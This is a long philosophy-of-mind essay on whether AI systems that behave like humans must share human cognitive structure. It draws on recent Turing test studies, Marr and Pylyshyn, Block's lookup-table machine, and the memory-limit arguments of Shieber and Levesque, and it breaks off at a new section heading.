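# Whether systems that behave like humans must share human cognitive structure

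## What it means to behave like a human and to share cognitive structure

Two machines can give the same answer to every sum and still work differently. To add 47 and 38, one machine adds the units, writes down 5, carries 1 and adds the tens, as children learn to do at school. The other starts at 47 and counts up by one 38 times. Both print 85. An observer can't tell the machines apart from their answers alone, but might by timing them, because the counting machine slows down as the second number grows, while the carrying machine slows down only as the numbers gain digits.

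Cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind both ask whether an artificial system that behaves as a person would must also have the same cognitive structure as a person. Cognitive structure here means the representations, memory, procedures and control by which a system gets from input to output, whatever it is made of. People who disagree about the answer often mean different things by "behaves as a person would", "the same structure" and "must", so these terms need to be clarified first.

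### Degrees of human-like behaviour

A claim that a system behaves like a human needs to specify a range of situations and a length of time. Five minutes of typed small talk with a stranger demands far less than months of open-ended conduct, in which the system would have to keep a promise it made two months earlier, pick up a new colleague's habits, and cope when the job changes. The range is easy to overstate. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes this criticism of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, arguing that success on many variants of one task is not generality, which requires success on tasks that differ in structure.

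We can also make the comparison stricter, without making it longer, by comparing errors and response times as well as answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like" systems in this way. A human-level system scores as well as people do. A human-like system also makes the same mistakes as people, hesitates over the same questions, and varies in its responses as a human population does. The two can differ widely. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, the people agreed with the official "correct" answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a model with a perfect score on that benchmark would be rather unlike a person.

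### Turing tests of current systems

Most of the controlled evidence on conversation comes from versions of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass for the human, and then decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass by language models in this three-party form, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer replication. The original experiments had 1,023 games of up to five minutes, in which 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. Some of the models were given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

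| System | Persona | Time limit | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
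| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

A rate of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the two apart. At 73%, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that a machine can match their idea of how people talk better than a given person does. The result also depended largely on the persona, since without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Most of the questioning was undemanding, with interrogators making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

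In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players got, and the model wrote its own role instructions instead of using a persona written by the researchers. In 36 games in Finnish, judges were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time, and otherwise undecided. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the difference in difficulty from a five-minute game was probably smaller than those times suggest, because judges asked only about five questions each and each participant was also answering someone else's questions.

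Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and also set no time limit. In 37 games, only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that models passed other tests because the time limits were short. That can hardly be the full explanation, since GPT-5 passed at fifteen minutes and ChatGPT 5.2 passed with no limit. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered.

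Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests, and that friendly conversation and aggressive probing by an expert can give opposite verdicts on the same system. The set-up affects the results. Segersven and Henttonen told their model to match the length of the human's answers. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), models wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, and people told humans from machines with 72% accuracy. So far, speech has been harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best synthetic English speech for human 37.8% of the time and real speakers 86.7% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used language models as judges. Given pairs of transcripts, the best model picked out the conversation between two humans about 78% of the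 time.

A stricter game requires the machine to pass for one particular person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues. These players chose the system over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance with so few rounds, and the game steers players away from the personal questions that would expose an impostor fastest.

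None of this evidence comes close to months of conduct, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours as a next step. Still, it is enough to make this a question about existing systems.

Systems can also match people's answers while reaching them differently. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. A classifier that saw only those scores did little better than guess, reaching 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With data on how each participant did the task, such as whether they switched after a loss or which items in a list they forgot, the figure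 rose to 0.88. In picture-selection CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, people and agents did equally well but clicked on the tiles in different patterns. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since the agents worked from screenshots and sent commands through software while people used their hands.

Click patterns and forgotten items are still behaviour. An observer can infer something about internal processes from them, as from timing the adding machines, because different procedures leave different traces. An observer who compares only final answers misses those traces.

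### Levels, equivalence and grain

The usual vocabulary for a system's internal structure comes from David Marr, a vision researcher who in 1982 set out three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry them out. An adding machine that carries digits and one that counts solve the same problem with different algorithms, and either could be made of brass wheels or silicon. Ying and colleagues point out that a machine can be human-like at one of these levels without being human-like at the others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the levels to AI, treating a model's training objective as a guide to the problem it solves, its systematic errors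 as clues to its algorithm, and its artificial neurons and circuits as an implementation that researchers can inspect directly.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist writing around the same time, made the comparison between two systems more precise. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same step-by-step procedure running on the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. For example, another carrying machine might work out 7 + 8 within each column by counting, while the original has the sums of single digits built in. Both machines carry, but their basic operations differ, so they are not strongly equivalent.

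A Turing test checks only for weak equivalence, and only over the few questions that one interrogator asks. Because people do not all answer alike, a system can be weakly equivalent to "a human" only in the looser sense that its responses fall within the range of human responses.

How much two systems share also depends on how finely one describes them. In a coarse description, the counting and carrying machines both hold two numbers in memory and transform them into a third. In a finer one they differ, because one counts and the other carries. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) quotes Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that a model under no restrictions could be any Turing machine, the abstract all-purpose computer, while a model under every possible restriction would be a whole human being. Marr's levels do not settle how fine the description should be either, since a single level can be divided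 further. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, splits the implementational level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its coupling with its environment. Almost any two competent systems share cognitive structure if the description is coarse enough, and no two people do if it is fine enough, so the claims worth arguing about use descriptions somewhere between these extremes.

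### A standard between weak and strong

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) take one such middle position in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, holding that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising. They compare systems on seven features of that activity. First, the solver makes many attempts and revises them. Second, it returns to the same material over time and carries earlier results forward. Third, it can tolerate not knowing and notice that a problem is badly posed. Fourth, the material it works on, such as a proof or a canvas, resists its efforts and changes the course of the work. Fifth, it judges which problems are worth pursuing. Sixth, it answers to others who challenge it. Seventh, the work changes the solver, so that it approaches the next problem differently.

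Two systems fully meet the standard when they share all seven features. Matching outputs are not enough, but the systems need not use the same algorithm. A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site goes through a recognisable version of the cycle, in which scouts sample sites, recruit others and send stop signals to supporters of rival sites. Richardson and colleagues judge that many current AI agents carry out trial and revision, and that those using tools respond to what the tools return. Several other features appear only on the surface of the agents' output, and no current system sets its own problem.

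An observer can score the features from a person's thinking aloud or a machine's record of its steps, so the same test works for both. But relying on this evidence limits what the standard can establish about internal structure. Two systems could score the same on all seven features and store information in quite different forms, and being answerable to others describes a solver's surroundings as much as its cognition. Richardson and colleagues set Pylyshyn's stricter standard aside for AI partly because they consider a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain. That is plausible, but whether the two share an algorithm is part of what is in dispute.

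They call their own seven-feature standard "strong equivalence" and use "hard equivalence" for what Pylyshyn called strong equivalence. Below, "strong equivalence" has Pylyshyn's meaning.

### Three senses of "must"

If shared structure is logically necessary, no conceivable system could behave like a human without it. One coherent description of an exception would refute the claim, even if nobody could ever build such a system. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, is meant to be such an exception.

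Physical necessity is a weaker claim, about systems that obey the laws of nature and have finite memory, time and energy. For example, it is logically possible for a machine to add by looking up every sum in a table. But for pairs of forty-digit numbers the table would need about 10<sup>80</sup> entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is physically impossible. A child with a pencil can add two such numbers by carrying, though carrying is not physically necessary, since other compact procedures would also work.

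Often "must" means only that shared structure is likely, given how engineers build and train these systems. A network that learns from worked sums might well learn to carry digits, either because the examples show carrying or because carrying is easy to learn. One exception would not refute this kind of claim, and supporting it requires examining many trained systems. Someone can consistently reject the logical claim, doubt the physical one and accept that shared structure is likely.

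### Four views

One view is that behaviour alone does not show which processes produced it, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

On another view, a system with limited memory and time cannot rely only on stored answers, so it must organise its processing. That organisation need not be the same as a human's.

Some go further and hold that a system needs a broadly human-like design to handle open-ended situations, in which it cannot determine beforehand what will matter. On this view, a machine that handles such situations as flexibly as people do would share the main parts of human cognition, at least in broad outline.

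Another view is that human cognition is a response to specifically human limits, such as short lives and slow communication with one another. Machines work under different limits, so on this view they will tend to become different kinds of mind, even where their behaviour overlaps with human behaviour.

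## The view that the same behaviour can come from very different internal processes

In the 1960s, philosophers made the first well-known case that different physical states can produce the same mental state, using pain as their example. Some materialists then held that pain is a particular physical state of the brain, much as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued that, for this theory to be true, the same physical-chemical state would have to occur in the brain of every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain, but never in a creature that cannot. Putnam accepted that this was possible, because the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and came out almost identical, so brains might have done the same. But the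 theory requires such a match for every mental state, so it fails if an octopus and a dog can both be hungry and hunger is physically different in the two.

Philosophers now call this possibility multiple realisation, meaning that different kinds of physical state can produce the same mental state. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. He pictured an organism as following a table of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of a system that, when it receives input 7 in state 13, produces output 32 and enters state 3. In Putnam's version, the rules hold only with certain probabilities. Either neurons or transistors could implement such a table.

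Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that throughout the sciences above physics, things of the same kind can take very different physical forms. Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good, applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a description in physics that covered them all would be a long list of different events. Fodor expected psychology to be like economics in this respect. A nervous system might achieve the same psychological end through many different neural processes, and an automaton might fit a psychological description without having any neurons.

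Critics doubt that minds vary this much in practice. Neuroscientists have learned about human vision by studying macaques, which suggests that the two species see by much the same mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports Nick Zangwill's complaint that nobody has proved multiple realisation across species. An octopus senses and moves so differently from a dog that its "hunger" may have different causes and effects, in which case it is not the same mental state. Lawrence Shapiro has argued that physical constraints allow fewer designs for a mind than Putnam supposed.

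Even if Putnam was right about pain, his 1967 argument leaves open only what a system is made of, which is less than people often take it to show. He wrote that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Functional organisation is close to what "cognitive structure" means here, so his argument gives some reason to think that systems that behave alike share cognitive structure. A silicon machine that went through exactly the same sequence of states as a person would be a perfect example of multiple realisation, and it would also share all of that person's cognitive structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Putnam went further in 1988 and argued that systems in different computational states can also share a mental state. Anyone who wants to leave open what cognitive structure a humanlike system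 has needs something like that stronger claim, that the organisation itself can differ while the behaviour stays the same. Ned Block published the best-known argument for that claim in 1981.

### Block's Martians

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

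He begins with a case in which a difference in processing does not affect intelligence. Martians arrive who act just as people do. Humans and Martians learn each other's languages, trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Psychologists from both planets then compare the two species and find that they work by quite different mechanisms, as if two design teams had made different choices throughout.

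Block gives an example of such a choice. Suppose engineers want a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. The machine could store the sentences in English and apply rules of inference to them directly. Or it could translate each sentence into an artificial language that shows its logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. Nobody would say that only one of these machines reasons. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because they made the other choice.

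### The stored-conversation machine

Block then looks for a system that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. He first strengthens the view he wants to refute, that intelligence is whatever passes a Turing test. Judges are unreliable, since they fell for the simple chatbot ELIZA and might reject a real intelligence for sounding mechanical. So Block drops the judge and grants that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, so that people who are paralysed or playing dumb still count. Intelligence then becomes the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, which seems hard to fake.

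Block's counterexample relies on stored conversations. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would.

Suppose an interrogator types "Do you like opera?" The machine finds every stored conversation that opens with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the interrogator answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. In a simpler version, the programmers store one branching tree with a single reply to each possible remark, and the machine follows the branches. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar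 table in 1956. Philosophers now often call Block's machine "Blockhead".

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. A two-way radio also passes on someone else's wit, but the person at the other end has to hear the question first. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine, so the capacity to answer them belongs to the machine. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes of stored conversations had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers, because it only matches and copies.

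Block thinks he can extend the case from typing to everything a person does. Eyes and ears respond only to differences above a certain size, so replacing their input with a fine enough digital version would not change behaviour. Only finitely many sequences of sensory input would then be possible in a given time, and a robot could store a response to each.

Block's argument implies only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored replies, cannot produce intelligence. Many other kinds might, so he can deny that the lookup machine is intelligent without chauvinistically denying intelligence to Martians whose processing differs from ours. He says that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more about what richness is. He doesn't think he needs to, because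 we can know that a definition of life that includes paper clips is wrong without having a better one.

### The size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that there are around 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, though he admits this figure is arbitrary. An hour's conversation takes perhaps a hundred sentences, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

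Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He still suggests ways to make it more feasible. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. The programmers could limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could use the tree version, in which only the interrogator's remarks multiply the branches. On Block's figures, that would still leave about 10<sup>750</sup> branches if half the sentences are the interrogator's. They could also accept weaker replies, since a real person in a long test gets bored, misreads things and rambles, and some of ELIZA's tricks would pass for that behaviour. Block grants that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

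The reply about logical possibility is a good answer to the view it targets. It also settles the logical version of the question about cognitive structure, since we can at least conceive of a system that behaves like a person for an hour without anything like a person's internal organisation. It does not refute the more limited claim that physically possible systems need organised processing. The natural starting point for that claim is the limits that physics sets on stored tables.

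Block also considers the objection that his machine works only for tests of a fixed length. He replies that the same is true of people, because they die. His critic can answer that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, whereas any given set of tapes must run out. Block "cheerfully" agrees, but points out that to describe this ideal person, the critic has to separate memory from language processing and both from motivation, which is already a theory about internal processes.

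### The proposal that intelligence must avoid exponential search

A more interesting objection came from artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid the exponential explosion of search. If each added step multiplies the work by ten, three added steps multiply it by a thousand. Block's machine is an extreme case, because its store multiplies at every turn of the conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block in 1978 that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids this explosion.

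Block first replies that anyone who amends the definition this way has accepted his point. The amended definition sets a condition on how the system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself. The condition is minimal, but it still makes the definition a form of psychologism.

His second answer is a dilemma about what it means to "avert" the explosion. If it means postponing the explosion long enough for the available memory to handle the tasks, then some economical version of his machine might pass a reasonable test and count as intelligent. If it means using a method whose resource needs never grow exponentially, then people might not count as intelligent, since for all anyone knows human thinking also uses methods that only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes.

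The first answer seems decisive, and the second less so. A defender of the amendment could require a system to sustain a conversation of a specified length using a memory of a specified size. People would meet a sensibly chosen requirement of this kind whether or not their methods eventually lead to a combinatorial explosion. Block's machine would meet it only if the programmers found ways to save far more memory than those he describes. He says that technical ingenuity might find them, which is possible, but he gives no reason to expect it.

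### Robots that simulate a person

Another of Block's reasons for distrusting the amendment is that one can produce human behaviour without either intelligence or an explosion. He sketches three robots to show this.

The first contains a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body. It calculates how they would all move in response to light and sound, to work out what the person's fingers would type. (Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience.) When the person would be doing philosophy, the robot types the same philosophy, but Block thinks it is only computing trajectories. The calculation may be far beyond any possible computer, but it does not grow as the table does, because continuing for another year only means solving the same equations repeatedly with the same apparatus.

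The second robot simulates the person's neurons, using an adequate future neuroscience. The third simulates the person's psychology. It holds a description of the person's psychological mechanisms and their current states, turns each input into a description, deduces what the person would do, and does it. Block thinks each robot is more likely to be physically possible than the one before.

To make the third robot seem less like a thinker, Block replaces its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing someone's psychology. When asked who its favourite philosopher is, the robot says "Heraclitus", because the tiny person has deduced from the manual that the person it describes would make this noise. The tiny person doesn't understand the question or the answer.

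Block says this argument is incomplete. Intuitions about little people inside robots are easy to sway. The philosopher William Lycan showed this by imagining someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a real brain, who would see molecules bouncing about but no sign of thought. Block also accepts that some symbol-manipulating systems with people inside would be intelligent, but he thinks this one isn't, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among a person's mental states.

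That last claim is doubtful, and it matters more for the question of structure than for Block's purposes. A computer could imitate the brass adding machine that carries digits, calculating the position of every wheel as it goes. When the real machine would carry a 1, the computer would add one to the number in its memory that represents the tens wheel. The computer's basic operations are nothing like turning wheels, so it isn't strongly equivalent to the brass machine. But at a coarser level of description, it produces the same intermediate results in the same order, and an engineer who inspected its memory would find the carrying there.

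Block's third robot is related to a person in much the same way. Its basic operations are deductions from a description, but if it works through the description step by step, it has to keep track of the person's memories, aims and inferences, and update each from the others. The neural simulation copies the person at an even finer level. The robots avoid the objection about size because they contain a detailed copy of a human being, so they are poor evidence that human behaviour can come from a radically different organisation. The stored-conversation machine, which nobody could build, is much better evidence of that.

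### Ben-Yami's objection

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the stored-conversation machine isn't intelligent, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is faulty, so the example supports a kind of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that for the purposes of psychology, what goes on inside may be chaos.

He argued briefly in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, that people can tell the machine lacks intelligence without knowing anything about its mechanism, because they know it can only reproduce answers its programmers gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. The machine fools the interrogator only because the interrogator doesn't know about this limit on its linguistic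 capacities.

Ben-Yami is right that the verdict doesn't depend on the details. Someone who knows only that all the replies were written beforehand will refuse to credit the machine with them, whether it uses tapes or a tree. It is less clear that this is a fact about behaviour. Block's definition of behaviour includes everything the machine would say if the interrogator had typed something different, and by that definition the machine's behaviour is faultless. Ben-Yami asks what the machine would say if its store had been different, but a machine with a different store has different internal workings. The accidental machine is also a problem for him. Nobody gave it any answers, so we can't withhold credit because of its history, only because of how it works.

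Ben-Yami wants the criteria for thought to be public but does not limit them to behaviour. He could reply that the origin of the answers is public, since people could discover it without looking inside the system. If so, he and Block both rely on where the answers came from, and they disagree partly over what to call that fact.

### A defence of the machine

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar (2026) argues, by contrast, that a machine of this kind would have a mind. In his version, surgeons replace a person's brain with a computer that runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets and exchanges radio signals with the person's nerves. At each moment, the computer looks up the current state of the senses in the first column of the open sheet. The second column holds a code for what the muscles should do, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next.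 If there were only one sheet, the machine would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn. Switching between many sheets makes its behaviour depend on everything that has happened to it.

Pelczar holds that beliefs, desires and intelligence consist in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and that the wiring in between doesn't matter. One of his arguments is that natural selection shaped brains chiefly for their cognitive traits and chiefly through what brains made bodies do, so those traits are input-output traits. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because an opponent can say that cognition includes the way a brain turns inputs into outputs.

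Pelczar spends more effort on the reasons people give for excluding the spreadsheets. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that the machine's earlier states don't shape its later ones in the right way, because everything is written down in advance. Pelczar replies that which sheet is open always depends on which sheets were open before. He adds that a person would still have a mind even if a demon had written down all their possible responses before they were born. He answers the complaint about exponential search by saying that a brain that wastes energy may still think, and that no particular level of efficiency marks where thinking starts.

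Like Block, Pelczar concedes that the machine would need more resources than the universe contains. He is more interested in artificial neural networks that might match a brain's inputs and outputs but have different wiring between them. Researchers can test whether trained networks differ from brains in this way.

### Being intelligent and being built like a person

These three philosophers disagree about whether the stored-conversation machine thinks, and about what would settle the question. None of them disputes that it would talk like a person while working nothing like one. So the case against a logical link between behaviour and structure doesn't depend on denying that the machine thinks. Even if Pelczar is right that it has a mind, that mind is a set of spreadsheets and isn't structured like a human one.

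Whether a system is intelligent and whether it is built like a person are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because the machine in Block's most famous example is both unintelligent and built unlike a person. His Martians, however, are intelligent but have different mechanisms from ours, and he thinks the robot that simulates a person's psychology is probably not intelligent, although it follows human psychology closely. Knowing that a system isn't built like a person is therefore not enough to conclude that it doesn't think, and we learn little about its design by deciding that it does.

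The Martians are the more important case for the question of structure, since they don't need an impossibly large memory. But Block only supposes that they exist. He doesn't show that creatures with very different mechanisms could match people for years, across trade, films and scientific journals, and the one difference he describes is fairly small. The machine that reasons in English and the machine that translates first both store sentences, apply rules to them and keep the conclusions, so they share a broad structure and differ only in the details. How much the mechanisms could differ in a creature that has a finite brain and must earn a living depends on physics and engineering as much as on concepts.

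## The view that limited memory and time require organised processing, but not human processing

Block's stored-conversation machine would need more entries than the universe has particles. Block could set that problem aside because he was asking what is conceivable, but a real machine has limited memory and must reply in a reasonable time. Several computer scientists have argued that these limits force a machine to work out most of its answers, reusing the same parts for different questions. It doesn't follow that those parts must be the ones people use.

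### How long stored conversations could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine of Block's kind could keep talking. He first estimated how much information speech carries. English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. At five letters a word and 200 words a minute, conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second.

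Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, and so doubles the size of the table. One extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. To find the longest conversation a store can cover, Shieber takes the base-2 logarithm of its capacity, which is the number of doublings that fill it, and divides by 16.7 bits per second.

He first imagines a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres across. It would hold about 2<sup>610</sup> bits, so it would last 610 ÷ 16.7 = 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the store would hold a thousand times as much and last 0.6 seconds longer.

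That figure is still too high, because a reply kept at the edge of such a store would take billions of years to arrive, even at the speed of light. A useful store can't extend farther than light travels during the conversation. Shieber recalculated the limit for smaller stores.

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, with instant signals | 36.6 seconds |
| Light can travel from the edge to the centre once during the conversation | 27.1 seconds |
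| Light can make one round trip | 26.9 seconds |
| Light can make 100 round trips | 25.7 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row uses a realistic density. The other rows assume one bit per Planck volume, which is probably far too high. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. On that assumption, the limit with one round trip falls to 18 seconds.

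The figures in seconds assume brisk speech, and people type more slowly than they talk, so counting words is safer. The universe-sized store covers about 120 words and the realistic one about 19. In Block's tree version, both figures double if each party does half the talking, but the realistic store still covers fewer than 40 words.

Storing only some of the possible conversations helps little. Leaving out half of them saves one bit, or 0.06 seconds, and keeping one in a million saves 1.2 seconds. An examiner would also soon find the gaps. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber supposes that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. An examiner tries 1,000 sequences chosen at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them.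 A machine without the general capacity would pass about once in 10<sup>27</sup> attempts. Real interrogators don't choose at random. Those in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk, and a store of common remarks would last longer against them.

Shieber accepts Block's argument that the lookup-table machine is logically possible. Behaviour alone therefore never proves that a system has organised processing, because the proof also needs a premise about the system's size. That premise assumes little, since no known conversational partner is larger than the Earth, but it concerns the system's insides. Also, as Block pointed out in 1981, the laws that rule out the machine are physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, people could think exactly as they do now and a lookup table could still imitate them.

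### Levesque's summation room

Conversation is hard to use in arguments of this kind, because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Hector Levesque (2009) therefore used sums instead in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a reply to the philosopher John Searle. In 1980, Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook that told him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to Chinese messages. He would seem to know Chinese without understanding a word, and he thought this would remain true if he memorised the book. Levesque objects that whether Searle would then understand Chinese depends on what is in the book.

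In Hector Levesque's thought experiment, a person who can't add sits in a room. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the totals back. The person looks up each list in Book A, which has ten billion chapters for the first number, ten billion sections in each chapter for the second, and so on through twenty levels. The person then copies out the total printed there, without doing any addition. But Book A needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries, so each atom in the observable universe would have to hold about 10<sup>120</sup> of them. A book with only 10<sup>20</sup> entries would have a 10<sup>-180</sup> chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

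Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two digits, from 00 to 18, and four short procedures. The simplest looks up a pair of digits in the table. Another uses those look-ups to add one digit to a three-digit running total, carrying where necessary. A third does this for every digit in a column. The last works through the columns from right to left, writes down the final digit of each column's total and carries the other two digits into the next column.

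Here is how Book B would add 47, 38 and 26, leaving out look-ups in which the carry is 0.

| Column | Digit | Running total before | Look-ups | Running total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 | 000 | 7 and 0 give 07 | 007 |
| Units | 8 | 007 | 8 and 7 give 15; 1 and 0 give 01 | 015 |
| Units | 6 | 015 | 6 and 5 give 11; 1 and 1 give 02 | 021 |
| Tens | 4 | 002 | 4 and 2 give 06 | 006 |
| Tens | 3 | 006 | 3 and 6 give 09 | 009 |
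| Tens | 2 | 009 | 2 and 9 give 11; 1 and 0 give 01 | 011 |

After the units column, the person writes down 1 and carries 02, so the tens column starts at 002. After the tens column, the person writes 011 in front of the 1, giving 0111, or 111. A full list has 200 digits and takes three look-ups per digit, or 600 in total. So a hundred entries, used repeatedly, replace the 10<sup>200</sup> entries that Book A uses once each.

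Levesque says that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they don't realise that the marks are numbers. The book's procedures are much the same as the ones children learn.

Levesque uses Book C to test whether the size of the table makes the difference. The book comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, a total of 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which in 2009 he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build. The person uses it to add the first number to zero, then adds the second number to the result, and continues down the list, noting any digits that overflow and dealing with them at the end. Almost all the work is looking things up, but Levesque counts this as addition too. Book B uses base 10, while Book C treats each ten-digit number as a single digit and so uses base 10<sup>10</sup>. He also describes an intermediate Book D, which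 takes digits two at a time and has a hundred-by-hundred table. Someone working in binary would need only a two-by-two table.

Levesque thinks the deciding factor is whether the method can be extended. With one more page, Book B could handle lists of any length, and Books C and D would need similarly small changes, but Book A can't be extended this way. He adds that if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone who used the device once would not be adding, because they could not tell from that single step how to deal with a longer list.

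Levesque concludes that any book that could exist and gave the right totals would embody addition. Once a table is too big, the only alternative is to split the numbers, operate on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure "addition" if it worked for all lists without outside help. His conclusion is convincing partly because this definition is so broad. He says the procedure could be roundabout or even bizarre and still count. His argument therefore supports shared structure at a coarse level, where all the feasible books split numbers up, store some partial sums and combine them. Books B and C are not strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, because the basic operations are sums of single digits in one and sums of ten-digit numbers in the other.

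### Limits on time

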